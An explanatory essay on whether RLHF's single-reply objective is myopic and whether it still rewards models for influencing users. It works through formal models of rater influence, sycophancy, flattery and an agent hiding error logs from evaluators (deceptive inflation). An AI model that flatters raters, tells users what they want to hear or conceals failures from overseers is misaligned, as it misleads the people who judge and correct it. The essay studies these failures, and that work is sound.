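# Is RLHF a Myopic Objective, and Does That Limit Its Incentives to Influence Users?

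## How RLHF works, and what "myopic" and "influence incentive" mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. Developers use it to turn a system that merely continues a text into an assistant whose answers people like. In its standard form, the training scores one reply at a time. A user who has grown attached to the model, or has come to share its opinions, might rate it more generously next week. But that later rating doesn't count towards the score of the reply that changed the user, so the training seems not to reward the change. Researchers who reason this way call the objective myopic, meaning that it considers only one step, and expect it to create no pressure towards changing users.

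### From human judgements to a trained model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, the model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and a rater, who may be a paid annotator or a user, picks the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate a reply. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards a particular next token (a word or a piece of one), whereas RLHF, as Lambert stresses, works on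 the whole response and also shows the model which kinds of response to avoid.

The step from choices to scores usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two candidate replies, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first. The reward model's score for a reply is $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so the scores have no natural zero. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the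 formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes how developers build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model. They remove the final layer, which turns the network's output into tokens, and train the rest to produce one number for a prompt and a response.

The language model in training goes by the name of the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a rule that gives each possible reply $y$ a probability in conversation $x$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

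$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score ($\mathbb{E}$ means an average) over prompts from a collection $D$ and the policy's replies to them. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. *DMoERM* (2024) writes the divergence as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own replies.

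Developers use this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised too hard for its score produces replies that score well but read badly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, found that human ratings peaked with $\beta$ at around 0.01 to 0.02. The results were poor with no penalty or with $\beta = 2$.

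### One step or many

The Markov decision process is reinforcement learning's standard way to describe problems in which actions have consequences. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$. In a chat, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's reply, the user's next message leads to a new state, and the reward is the score. A step can be modelled as either a token or a whole turn, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) switches freely between these two descriptions of RLHF.

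A policy in such a process aims at the return, a sum of rewards over time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The left-hand version stops after a horizon of $H$ steps. The right-hand version never stops but shrinks rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Setting $H = 1$ or $\gamma = 0$ makes the objective "myopic", which means only that each action gets credit for its immediate reward and not for later ones.

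In a contextual bandit, the system sees a context, acts, and receives a reward for that action alone, and the action has no effect on the next context. *OpenRLHF* describes the last stage of RLHF as a "bandit environment" that presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. A myopic objective differs from a bandit because it can also apply where actions do affect later situations, but it leaves those effects out of the reward it counts. Conversations with people are such a setting, since what a chatbot tells someone on Monday can affect what they ask on Tuesday.

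*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of the horizon $H$. It can be the length of the whole episode, or how far ahead a system plans at each step of a longer episode. Suppose a system can either stay put and earn 1 per step, or leave for a bigger prize and earn nothing afterward. If the episode lasts $H$ steps, the best plan is to stay until the last step and then leave. If the episode never ends and the system replans at each step with $H$ greater than 1, its best plan is always to stay now and leave later, so it never leaves. With $H = 1$, it leaves immediately.

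### When the scorer can change

Both the ordinary decision process and the Bradley-Terry formula use one fixed scoring function. But a person's verdict on a reply depends on what they want, what they believe and what mood they are in, and a conversation can alter all of these. Carroll and colleagues model this with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$. Here $\theta \in \Theta$ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything in them that affects how they evaluate what the system does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so one action can change both the situation and the person who judges it.

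Their simplest example has a man called Bob and a recommender that can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. Each of the two Bobs scores both actions:

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

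No policy is best by both rows. Whoever builds the system has to decide whose scores count, and when.

Carroll and colleagues argue that including $\theta$ in the state, and using a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't avoid the decision about which version of a person's preferences to satisfy. On one reading, this approach implicitly evaluates each action by the preferences the person has at that moment, which is only one of several possible rules and not an obviously good one. On another reading, it leaves the choice open. Their argument seems right, because the notation can represent the change in Bob's preferences but doesn't determine whether to satisfy the old ones or the new ones.

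"Cognitive state" is a broad term, so "reward change" is broad too. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique for learning rewards would return if applied to that person in their present state. Such techniques pick up biases and passing appetites along with considered preferences. They would register a change in someone who no longer wants breakfast because he has just eaten it, and Carroll and colleagues concede that "reward change" is a debatable name for that.

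### Influence and the incentive to influence

Saying that a system influenced someone means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For the baseline, Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. The three definitions that follow use $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through.

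- The natural reward evolution is the distribution $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$: how the person would have developed, chance included, with the system inactive.
- A policy $\pi$ influences the person if $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$, that is, if it makes any difference to that development.
- An objective creates an influence incentive if $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under it.

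Bob's case shows how the third definition depends on the objective, because we can change the objective while keeping his psychology and the available actions the same. If a designer scores every action by the top row of the table, whatever state Bob is in, the best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories. He stays as he was, and there is no influence incentive. If the designer instead scores every action by the bottom row, the best policy is to convert him at once and keep him converted.

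These definitions don't distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who doesn't want her artificial personal trainer to nudge her while she is slumped on the couch, but is glad of the nudges once she is up and moving. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, yet most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to get Diana off the couch. The formal structure therefore doesn't capture what makes the two cases different.

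The baseline is also hard to choose, because it isn't obvious what "doing nothing" means for a system whose job is to respond. In an example about a news recommender, the paper treats ordinary news as the inactive choice, while acknowledging that this is somewhat arbitrary. For a chatbot, the natural candidate is silence. Compared with silence, however, a correct answer to a factual question can count as influence, since it changes what the user believes and so perhaps how they judge the next answer. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the KL penalty is no substitute for $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, because it also produces responses, which can influence people before any reinforcement learning has begun. An influence incentive in this sense is therefore not necessarily a problem. The worry about RLHF is specifically about influence that is rewarded because it leads to better ratings.

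An older concept, the instrumental control incentive, comes closer to that worry. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it using causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which, with special nodes for a decision and for the utility that the decision is meant to maximise. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it can affect its utility through that variable. In one example, a system chooses posts to show a user, the posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user click more predictably, but the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions because it can affect clicks through them.

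To isolate that route, Everitt and colleagues ask how many clicks the default posts would get from a user whose opinions had been shaped by some other posts. For a variable $X$, utility $\mathcal{U}$ and decision $d$, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility when only $X$ responds as if the decision had been $d$. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier version of part of this work, gives a rough test: if $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \neq \mathcal{U}$ for some $d$, the system can gain from controlling $X$, or lose from being unable to. If no chain of arrows leads from $X$ to the utility, the system cannot gain from controlling $X$.

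This older definition is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' because it leaves out accidental side effects. They imagine an objective that rewards a policy only for acting randomly. The optimal policy's random actions may well shift people's cognitive states. That is an influence incentive under their definition but not under the older one, because the shift contributes nothing to the score.

A less contrived case is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would come to hate the life. An assistant that scores everything by Derek's initial wishes gains nothing by changing them, because it never counts his later opinions. It still does best by urging him to become a poet, and doing so changes him. The same thing happens under a myopic objective in the paper's list of optimal policies. Removing later rewards from the objective removes the incentive to influence users for the sake of those rewards,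 but influence can still occur as a side effect.

Carroll and colleagues defend the wider definition because side effects are not reliably harmless, and they cite simulated recommender systems from earlier work as evidence. That is a good reason for someone who wants to know what will happen to users. The narrower concept is often more useful in the dispute over myopia, since the myopic argument is about which behavior earns reward.

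Both kinds of incentive are properties of an objective. They describe the policies that would maximise it, but training produces one particular policy, which may be far from optimal. Training can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce, so an objective may reward a form of influence that the model never learns. A model may also learn to influence people when the objective has no incentive for it. The definition requires every optimal policy to influence people, so there is no incentive if even one leaves them alone, but training may still produce one that influences them. The horizon of the objective also doesn't determine how far ahead the trained model reasons. Finding out whether a given model tries to change its users therefore requires examining the model.

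## The view that RLHF optimises one reply at a time

Whether an objective rewards influence on users depends on which consequences of a reply affect the reward, and in standard RLHF very few do. Each training episode ends once the policy's reply to a stored conversation is scored, so no user ever responds to it. If the reply would have made a real user more trusting or easier to please, it earns no reward for that effect, which could only have appeared in later messages that training never generates.

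### The whole reply as one action

In the 2024 paper that introduced Bob, Carroll and colleagues match existing training methods with the objectives they define. Taking the turn as the step, they liken standard RLHF for language models to an objective they call myopic reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big]$$

This expression has no sum over time. Carroll and colleagues make the match because developers generally optimise the score of the next response, not of the whole conversation. In a twenty-turn conversation, the trained model then acts like a system that replans at every turn with a horizon of 1. They offer these matches as rough, because each depends on what counts as a step and on whose feedback the reward model learned from.

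*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as a bandit problem and argues that developers had been using more complex reinforcement learning methods than RLHF needs. The usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which treats every token as an action and trains an extra network to estimate how much reward is still to come from a half-finished reply. But the reward model only scores finished replies. The paper therefore proposes treating the whole reply as one action and the prompt as the only state, which makes it possible to use REINFORCE, a much simpler algorithm from the early 1990s.

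Experiments tested the idea on Llama and Pythia models, with one dataset of summaries and another of helpful and harmless dialogue. The simplest policy gradient method beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the model and dataset, and modelling half-finished replies brought no benefit. The experiments measured the quality of replies, not influence on users. They do suggest that describing a whole reply as one action is more than a convenient simplification, since training works at least as well when the algorithm treats it that way.

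The description is also older than chatbots. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) traces it to machine translation systems that learned from users' feedback, in which researchers treated a full translated sentence as a single action.

*Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) points out a mathematical advantage of this version, which is that the best policy has an exact formula. In the notation used so far, it is

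$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for conversation $x$ add up to 1. Everything on the right-hand side concerns this one conversation and the possible replies to it. Suppose two replies were equally likely before training, the second scores one point less than the first, and $\beta = 0.5$. The optimal policy then makes the first reply $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. That ratio would be the same if the second reply would have doubled every rating the user gave for the next year. A real network can't fit each conversation separately, so training only approximates the formula, but the formula is what it approximates.

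### The missing term

Policy gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO work by moving the policy's parameters in the direction that raises average reward. Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward model's score for a reply minus the KL penalty on it, $R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. For a single turn, the direction is

$$\nabla J_{1} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

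The factor $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that would make reply $y$ more likely, and $R(x,y)$ scales that change. Ahmadian and colleagues use this form.

Now suppose that the policy talks with a user for $K$ turns and the developers want to maximise the total reward. Each new prompt $x_{t+1}$ consists of the previous prompt $x_t$, the policy's reply $y_t$ and whatever the user wrote back. The gradient becomes

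$$\nabla J_{K} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{K} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x_t) \left( R(x_t, y_t) + \sum_{k=t+1}^{K} R(x_k, y_k) \right) \right]$$

The first term in the large brackets is the reply's own reward, and the second is the reward from all later turns. One-turn RLHF has no second term. An effect on the user could increase the reward only through this term, because later prompts contain the user's later messages and later scores may depend on what the user by then wants or believes. Without it, a reply that distorts the user's judgement is reinforced exactly as strongly as an equally high-scoring reply that does not.

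The algorithm usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, so that replies which do better than expected become more likely and the rest become less likely. Ahmadian and colleagues favour a method called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which generates several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's score with the average of the others. If three replies score 6, 4 and 2, their baselines are 3, 4 and 5, and the differences are +3, 0 and −3. If the user in the prompt is in such a generous mood that all three replies score 10 points more, the differences stay the same. A reply therefore becomes more likely because it scores higher than the policy's other attempts at the same point in the same conversation, not because the user is generous.

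### When the token is the step

PPO's token-by-token description seems to threaten this argument, since a reply of 500 tokens then has a horizon of 500. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $s_i$, and each new token $y_i$ is an action. As Ahmadian and colleagues describe the set-up, every token carries its share of the KL penalty, but only the final one, a marker that ends the reply, earns the reward model's score. For a reply of $T$ tokens, the return from token $t$ onward is therefore

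$$G_t = r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}$$

RLHF gives the first word of a reply credit for the score of the complete reply. A policy can therefore learn to begin with a dull concession because it makes the conclusion more convincing. Within a single reply, RLHF is not myopic, and the algorithm does best when it takes the whole reply into account. When Ahmadian and colleagues made PPO rely more on estimates of future reward and less on the actual return, the reward it reached fell steadily.

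RLHF sums rewards only up to the end of the reply, whatever the discount factor $\gamma$, so rewards from the next turn never enter the sum. Lambert reports that virtually all implementations set $\gamma$ to 1. In many reinforcement learning problems, this would give rewards in the distant future as much weight as immediate ones. In RLHF, it only gives the early tokens of a reply full credit for its score, because the reward model scores the reply as a whole. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token of a 500-token reply would get less than 1% of that credit.

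Treating each token as a step doesn't bring a user into the training either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the transition function for this version, which appends the chosen token to the text so far. The next state is therefore certain and doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Choosing tokens or replies as the step changes how the algorithm divides credit within a reply, but the boundary stays at the end of the reply. The choice also affects how the training within that boundary is classified. When the step is a token, Carroll and colleagues liken the training to final reward, in which the rater judges from the state the reply has left them in.

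### Bob at horizons of one, two and three

The missing term can make a large difference, as Bob's case shows. As before, natural Bob scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy content at 100.

Suppose the designers use what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, which scores each action by the cognitive state Bob is in when the system takes it. Bob begins in his natural state. A recommender that never shows him conspiracy theories receives 10 at every step. One that always shows them receives −100 at the first step, because Bob still evaluates it from his natural state, and 100 at each later step.

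| Horizon | Never show conspiracy content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

At horizons of 1 and 2, the best plan is to leave Bob alone. At a horizon of 3, converting him pays for itself. Mixed plans do no better: waiting one step before converting him, for instance, earns only 10 over three steps. In general, constant inaction earns $10H$ and constant influence earns $100H - 200$, so influence wins whenever $H$ is greater than 2. (A table in the paper's appendix lists influence as optimal for a system that replans with any horizon above 1. That doesn't fit these numbers, since at a horizon of 2 a system that starts with natural Bob still does better by leaving him alone, and the main text gives the correct threshold.)

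Discounting leads to the same conclusion. If the interaction never ends, inaction is worth $10/(1-\gamma)$ and constant influence is worth $-100 + 100\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Influence is better once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.55, so a system doesn't need to weight future reward especially heavily to have an incentive to turn the user into a conspiracy theorist. At $\gamma = 0$, the myopic case, inaction is better because influence brings an immediate loss of 100 and its later benefits have no weight.

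This protection has limits even within the example. Carroll and colleagues find that the myopic policy leaves natural Bob alone but keeps showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them, because he immediately scores them at 100. Doing nothing would let him recover, but a myopic system has no incentive to choose that. The result also depends on natural Bob's strong dislike of the material. If he scored it at 11 instead of −100, even a system with a horizon of 1 would show it to him, and he would become a conspiracy theorist as a side effect.

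### The case for keeping systems myopic

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by learning what its users like, but also by making them more predictable or driving the unpredictable ones away. These last two are examples of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system's outputs alter the people or data it later encounters. Krueger and colleagues expect the same problem wherever training uses human feedback, because a system can satisfy people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

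The argument for myopia depends on a distinction between incentives that are present and incentives that a learner can respond to. An incentive is present if some behavior would improve performance, and it is hidden if the learner nevertheless acts as though it were absent. Changing the users can only improve future performance, so a learner that gets credit only for current performance should have no reason to learn to change them.

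One attraction of this approach is that designers can remove the reward for a whole class of manipulative tactics without listing them in advance or knowing what they would look like. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since people sometimes change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. A system that lost reward whenever a user's opinions changed might earn more by keeping good arguments from that user. A myopic system would have no incentive either to change those opinions or to preserve them.

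Standard RLHF seems even safer in this respect than the myopic systems Krueger and colleagues mainly had in mind. Those systems act in an environment that responds to them, so an incentive to change that environment exists, and the designers rely on the learner not to find it. If RLHF's prompts come from a stored collection, changing a user can't improve any later training score, so the incentive is absent during training. This is closer to ordinary supervised learning on independent examples, which Krueger and colleagues class as free of the problem.

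Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the simpler point in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a longer horizon gives a system more opportunity to manipulate users. A recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually. They mention that several large platforms appear to be considering a switch to long-term measures of engagement, partly to reduce clickbait, and they worry that this could allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect and measure.

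The 2024 paper on changing reward functions cites both of these works as arguing that developers should keep systems myopic. That is a fair reading of Krueger and colleagues, though they warn that myopia is "non-trivial to implement" and their experiments support the warning. For the 2023 paper on manipulation, the reading goes a little too far. In that paper, Carroll and colleagues give a reason to be wary of long horizons, but the remedies in their conclusion are easier auditing, better incentives for companies and better public understanding of how these systems work. They also think that RLHF probably does reward a model for winning raters' approval by any available means, so they can't have thought a short horizon was enough.

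### What the view requires

The argument from the missing term holds for a particular kind of training, and it needs five conditions.

- Each reply gets its own score. If a rater gave one verdict on a ten-turn conversation and the algorithm applied it to all ten replies, the first reply would earn credit for how the user felt at the end.
- No score includes results from later turns. Adding up the scores of later replies would break this condition openly. A single score that predicted whether the user would come back tomorrow would break it too, because the number would already contain the later result.
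- The policy can't affect its prompts. *One Framework to Rule Them All* bases the bandit description on this condition. A collection of prompts that developers fix before training satisfies this. Prompts from people who have been talking to the current model may not.
- The reward model stays fixed. A frozen network has no moods or opinions for the policy to alter, however many replies it scores. But *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), which also describes RLHF as a contextual bandit, notes that developers who retrain the reward model on data from users create a second feedback loop. Users whom one version of the model has changed could then help to decide what the next version gets rewarded for.
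- Nobody selects models for their long-term results. Developers try out many settings and keep the models they like best. If they keep those whose users stay longest, their choice can favour influence that no single update rewarded.

The objective is myopic if it scores each reply separately and excludes later results. The remaining conditions matter because a change in users could still affect later training by a route that isn't part of the objective.

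RLHF can optimise one reply at a time even when prompts include earlier turns of a conversation. Developers often train on such prompts, and one might contain a user's question, a flattering answer from an assistant, and a warm message of thanks with a second question. The policy writes the next reply, $y$, and its score may well depend on everything in the prompt, $x$. But the update contains only $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, so this score does nothing to make flattering answers like the one in $x$ more likely, even if an earlier version of the same model wrote that answer. The user's warmth also makes no difference when the algorithm compares several replies to the same prompt, because it is the same for all of them.

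The policy does learn to adapt its replies to the conversation so far. It may write differently to a warm user and a suspicious one, just as the myopic recommender treats the two Bobs differently. Because the same parameters produce every reply, a habit that scores well late in conversations may also start to appear at the beginning of them. It spreads because it scored well immediately, and no earlier reply gets credit for making the user more receptive. Developers would restore the missing term if they let the current policy talk to a real or simulated user for several turns and then credited its first reply with the scores of the later ones.

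## The view that one reply is enough to influence the rater

People rate a reply after reading it. By then it may have flattered them, reassured them or left them with a false belief, and their rating reflects these effects. Critics of the myopic argument point out that training on single replies rewards such effects. The effects enter the one-turn gradient through $R(x,y)$, the reply's own reward, so leaving out the rewards of later turns doesn't remove them.

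Comparing several replies to the same prompt doesn't remove them either. In the earlier RLOO example, three replies scored 6, 4 and 2, and a user's good mood in the prompt made no difference because it raised all three scores equally. Now suppose the third reply itself puts the rater in a good mood and gains 5 points as a result. The scores become 6, 4 and 7. The third reply's lead over the average of the other two goes from −3 to +2, so training makes the worst reply more likely.

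### Which Bob gives the score

Carroll and colleagues describe an objective called final reward, which scores every action by the person's cognitive state at the end of the interaction:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The only difference from real-time reward is that $\theta_H$ replaces $\theta_t$. The usual reason for judging in retrospect is that people refine their views over time, so someone who has finished an explanation is better placed to assess it than someone who has just started. But under the formula, any change in the person counts as a refinement, including one the system caused by manipulation. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche for influence incentives".

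Bob's case shows the effect with a horizon of 1. He starts in his natural state, and the recommender acts once.

| Who scores the single action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before the action (real-time reward) | 10 | −100 |
| Bob after the action (final reward) | 10 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, the recommender does best to leave Bob alone. Under final reward, it does best to convert him, even though the horizon is the same. Natural Bob's score of −100 made conversion the worse choice under real-time reward, but it no longer counts because Bob has already been converted when he gives his score. The result is the same at longer horizons, since over $H$ steps constant influence earns $100H$ and constant inaction earns $10H$.

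Rating afterwards doesn't always favour influence. In another example from the same paper, clickbait leaves users disillusioned, so final reward favours ordinary news. Influence that annoys people by the time they rate it loses points, so final reward favours influence that people are content with once it has worked.

Carroll and colleagues say that standard RLHF resembles myopic reward if each step is a turn, and final reward if each step is a token. They admit that the token reading is "somewhat stretching" the idea of preference change, since it assumes that every extra token could change what the reader wants.

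The two readings are compatible because an objective's horizon is separate from the state of the rater who does the scoring. Even when each step is one turn, Carroll and colleagues allow that the reward model may represent either $R_{\theta_0}$, the rater before the reply, or $R_{\theta_1}$, the rater after it. An objective that maximises $R_{\theta_1}(s_0, a_0, s_1)$ has a horizon of 1 and also scores from the rater's final state. For a written reply, $R_{\theta_1}$ seems the better description, because the rater has to read the reply before rating it.

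The token reading also assumes that raters return to the same starting state before they read each reply. In practice, one person usually reads both replies and then chooses. If Bob sees the conspiracy content last, he judges as a conspiracy theorist and scores the conspiracy content 100 and the inactive option −100. If he sees the inactive option last, and it has returned him to his natural state, he scores the conspiracy content −100 and the inactive option 10. His choice then depends on the order in which he reads them. No real reply has such a drastic effect, but a rater who compares two replies side by side may still not judge them neutrally.

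### What a single reply can do

Carroll and colleagues expect that, without special measures, RLHF may lead a model to win annotators over "by any available means", including flattery, authoritativeness and hiding information. Praising a question can make the rater like the assistant more without improving the answer. A rater who can't check a legal or medical answer may take an authoritative tone as a sign that it is right, and an honest reply that admits doubt then looks weaker than a confident wrong one. Hiding information works because raters can't mark a reply down for a drawback they don't know about.

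The prompt can also reveal what someone hopes to hear. A person who asks for comments on "the business plan I've finally had the courage to write" has shown a lot about which comments will please them. Telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy. In Carroll and colleagues' account, the model in effect infers part of the user's cognitive state from the conversation and adjusts its reply to gain approval, which it can do in a single step without any change to the ordinary set-up.

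Unlike flattery and false confidence, sycophancy doesn't have to change the rater. Someone who is told that their mistaken opinion is correct may simply keep believing it. The objective can therefore reward sycophancy even if the score comes from the rater's original state. Similarly, the myopic recommender keeps showing conspiracy theories to Bob if he already believes them. Under the definition based on an inactive system, this still counts as influence if the person would otherwise have changed their mind. The case for one-step sycophancy thus rests on a weaker assumption than the case for flattery, because it requires only that the rater prefers agreement, while flattery has to change the rater's state before the verdict.

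### When the rater can't see everything

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the argument about omission a mathematical form. In their model, the policy observes everything that happens, but the human evaluator observes only part of it. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest, estimates how good each course of events was, and chooses between them with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. When each state always produces the same observation, the reward model therefore learns

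$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))}\big[G(\vec{s}\,')\big]$$

Here $\vec{s}$ is what really happened, $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$ is what the evaluator saw of it, $B$ is their belief about what might have produced those observations, and $G$ is the true value. A policy $\pi$ has an average true value $J(\pi)$ and an average apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

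In their main example, an AI agent installs software on a computer, and the evaluator reads only the log. Installing the graphics drivers earns 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one, and the installation works half the time.

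After a hidden failure, which has a true value of -5, the log shows only that the drivers are in place. The log would look the same if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped, which has a true value of 1. If the evaluator thinks the two explanations are equally likely, they estimate the value at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$.

| | Log errors openly | Hide errors |
|---|---|---|
| True value if CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
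| True value if it fails | −4 | −5 |
| Apparent value if it fails | −4 | −2 |
| Average true value, $J$ | 3.5 | 3 |
| Average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worth half a point less than logging them but looks one point better to the evaluator, so RLHF selects it. With these values, this happens as long as the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 5/6, or about 83%.

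Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with a policy that has the highest true value, it increases both the evaluator's average overestimate and the apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$. Here, the policy with the highest true value logs errors openly. Hiding them increases the overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5.

A suspicious evaluator creates the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. The agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but this evaluator values that at −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly, so RLHF selects the attempt even though it will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The policy reduces the evaluator's average underestimate,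 here from 5.4 to 0, at the expense of average true value, which falls from 1 to −2.5.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviews Emmons, who co-wrote the paper and illustrates both failures with a child told to clean the house. The child commits deceptive inflation by sweeping debris under the couch, and overjustification by carrying the broom through the living room just so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, see it. Emmons also stresses that the definitions don't require a system that understands what people believe. Trial and error is enough, because behavior that earns more approval becomes more common whether or not the system represents why the behavior earns it.

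The paper's central theorem covers cases where each state always produces the same observation. In these cases, a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any policy that is best by true value but not by apparent value. The theorem doesn't imply that RLHF always leads to deception, because it doesn't apply when the policy that looks best is also truly best.

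This bears directly on the dispute over myopia because the evaluator gives one verdict on the whole episode, and no later verdict enters the calculation. The agent issues up to three commands, but it makes all its decisions before the only chance event, so training amounts to a single choice among six plans. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator has one fixed reward function, so a false belief about what happened is enough to influence the verdict without any change in the evaluator's taste.

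Lang and colleagues' model probably understates the problem for chatbots. They assume that the evaluator's observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. This excludes an agent that simply tells people how well it has done, and a chatbot's reply consists largely of such claims. On the other hand, their experiments used simulated evaluators in these same small examples, so although the results closely match the theory, they test the calculation and not how real raters behave.

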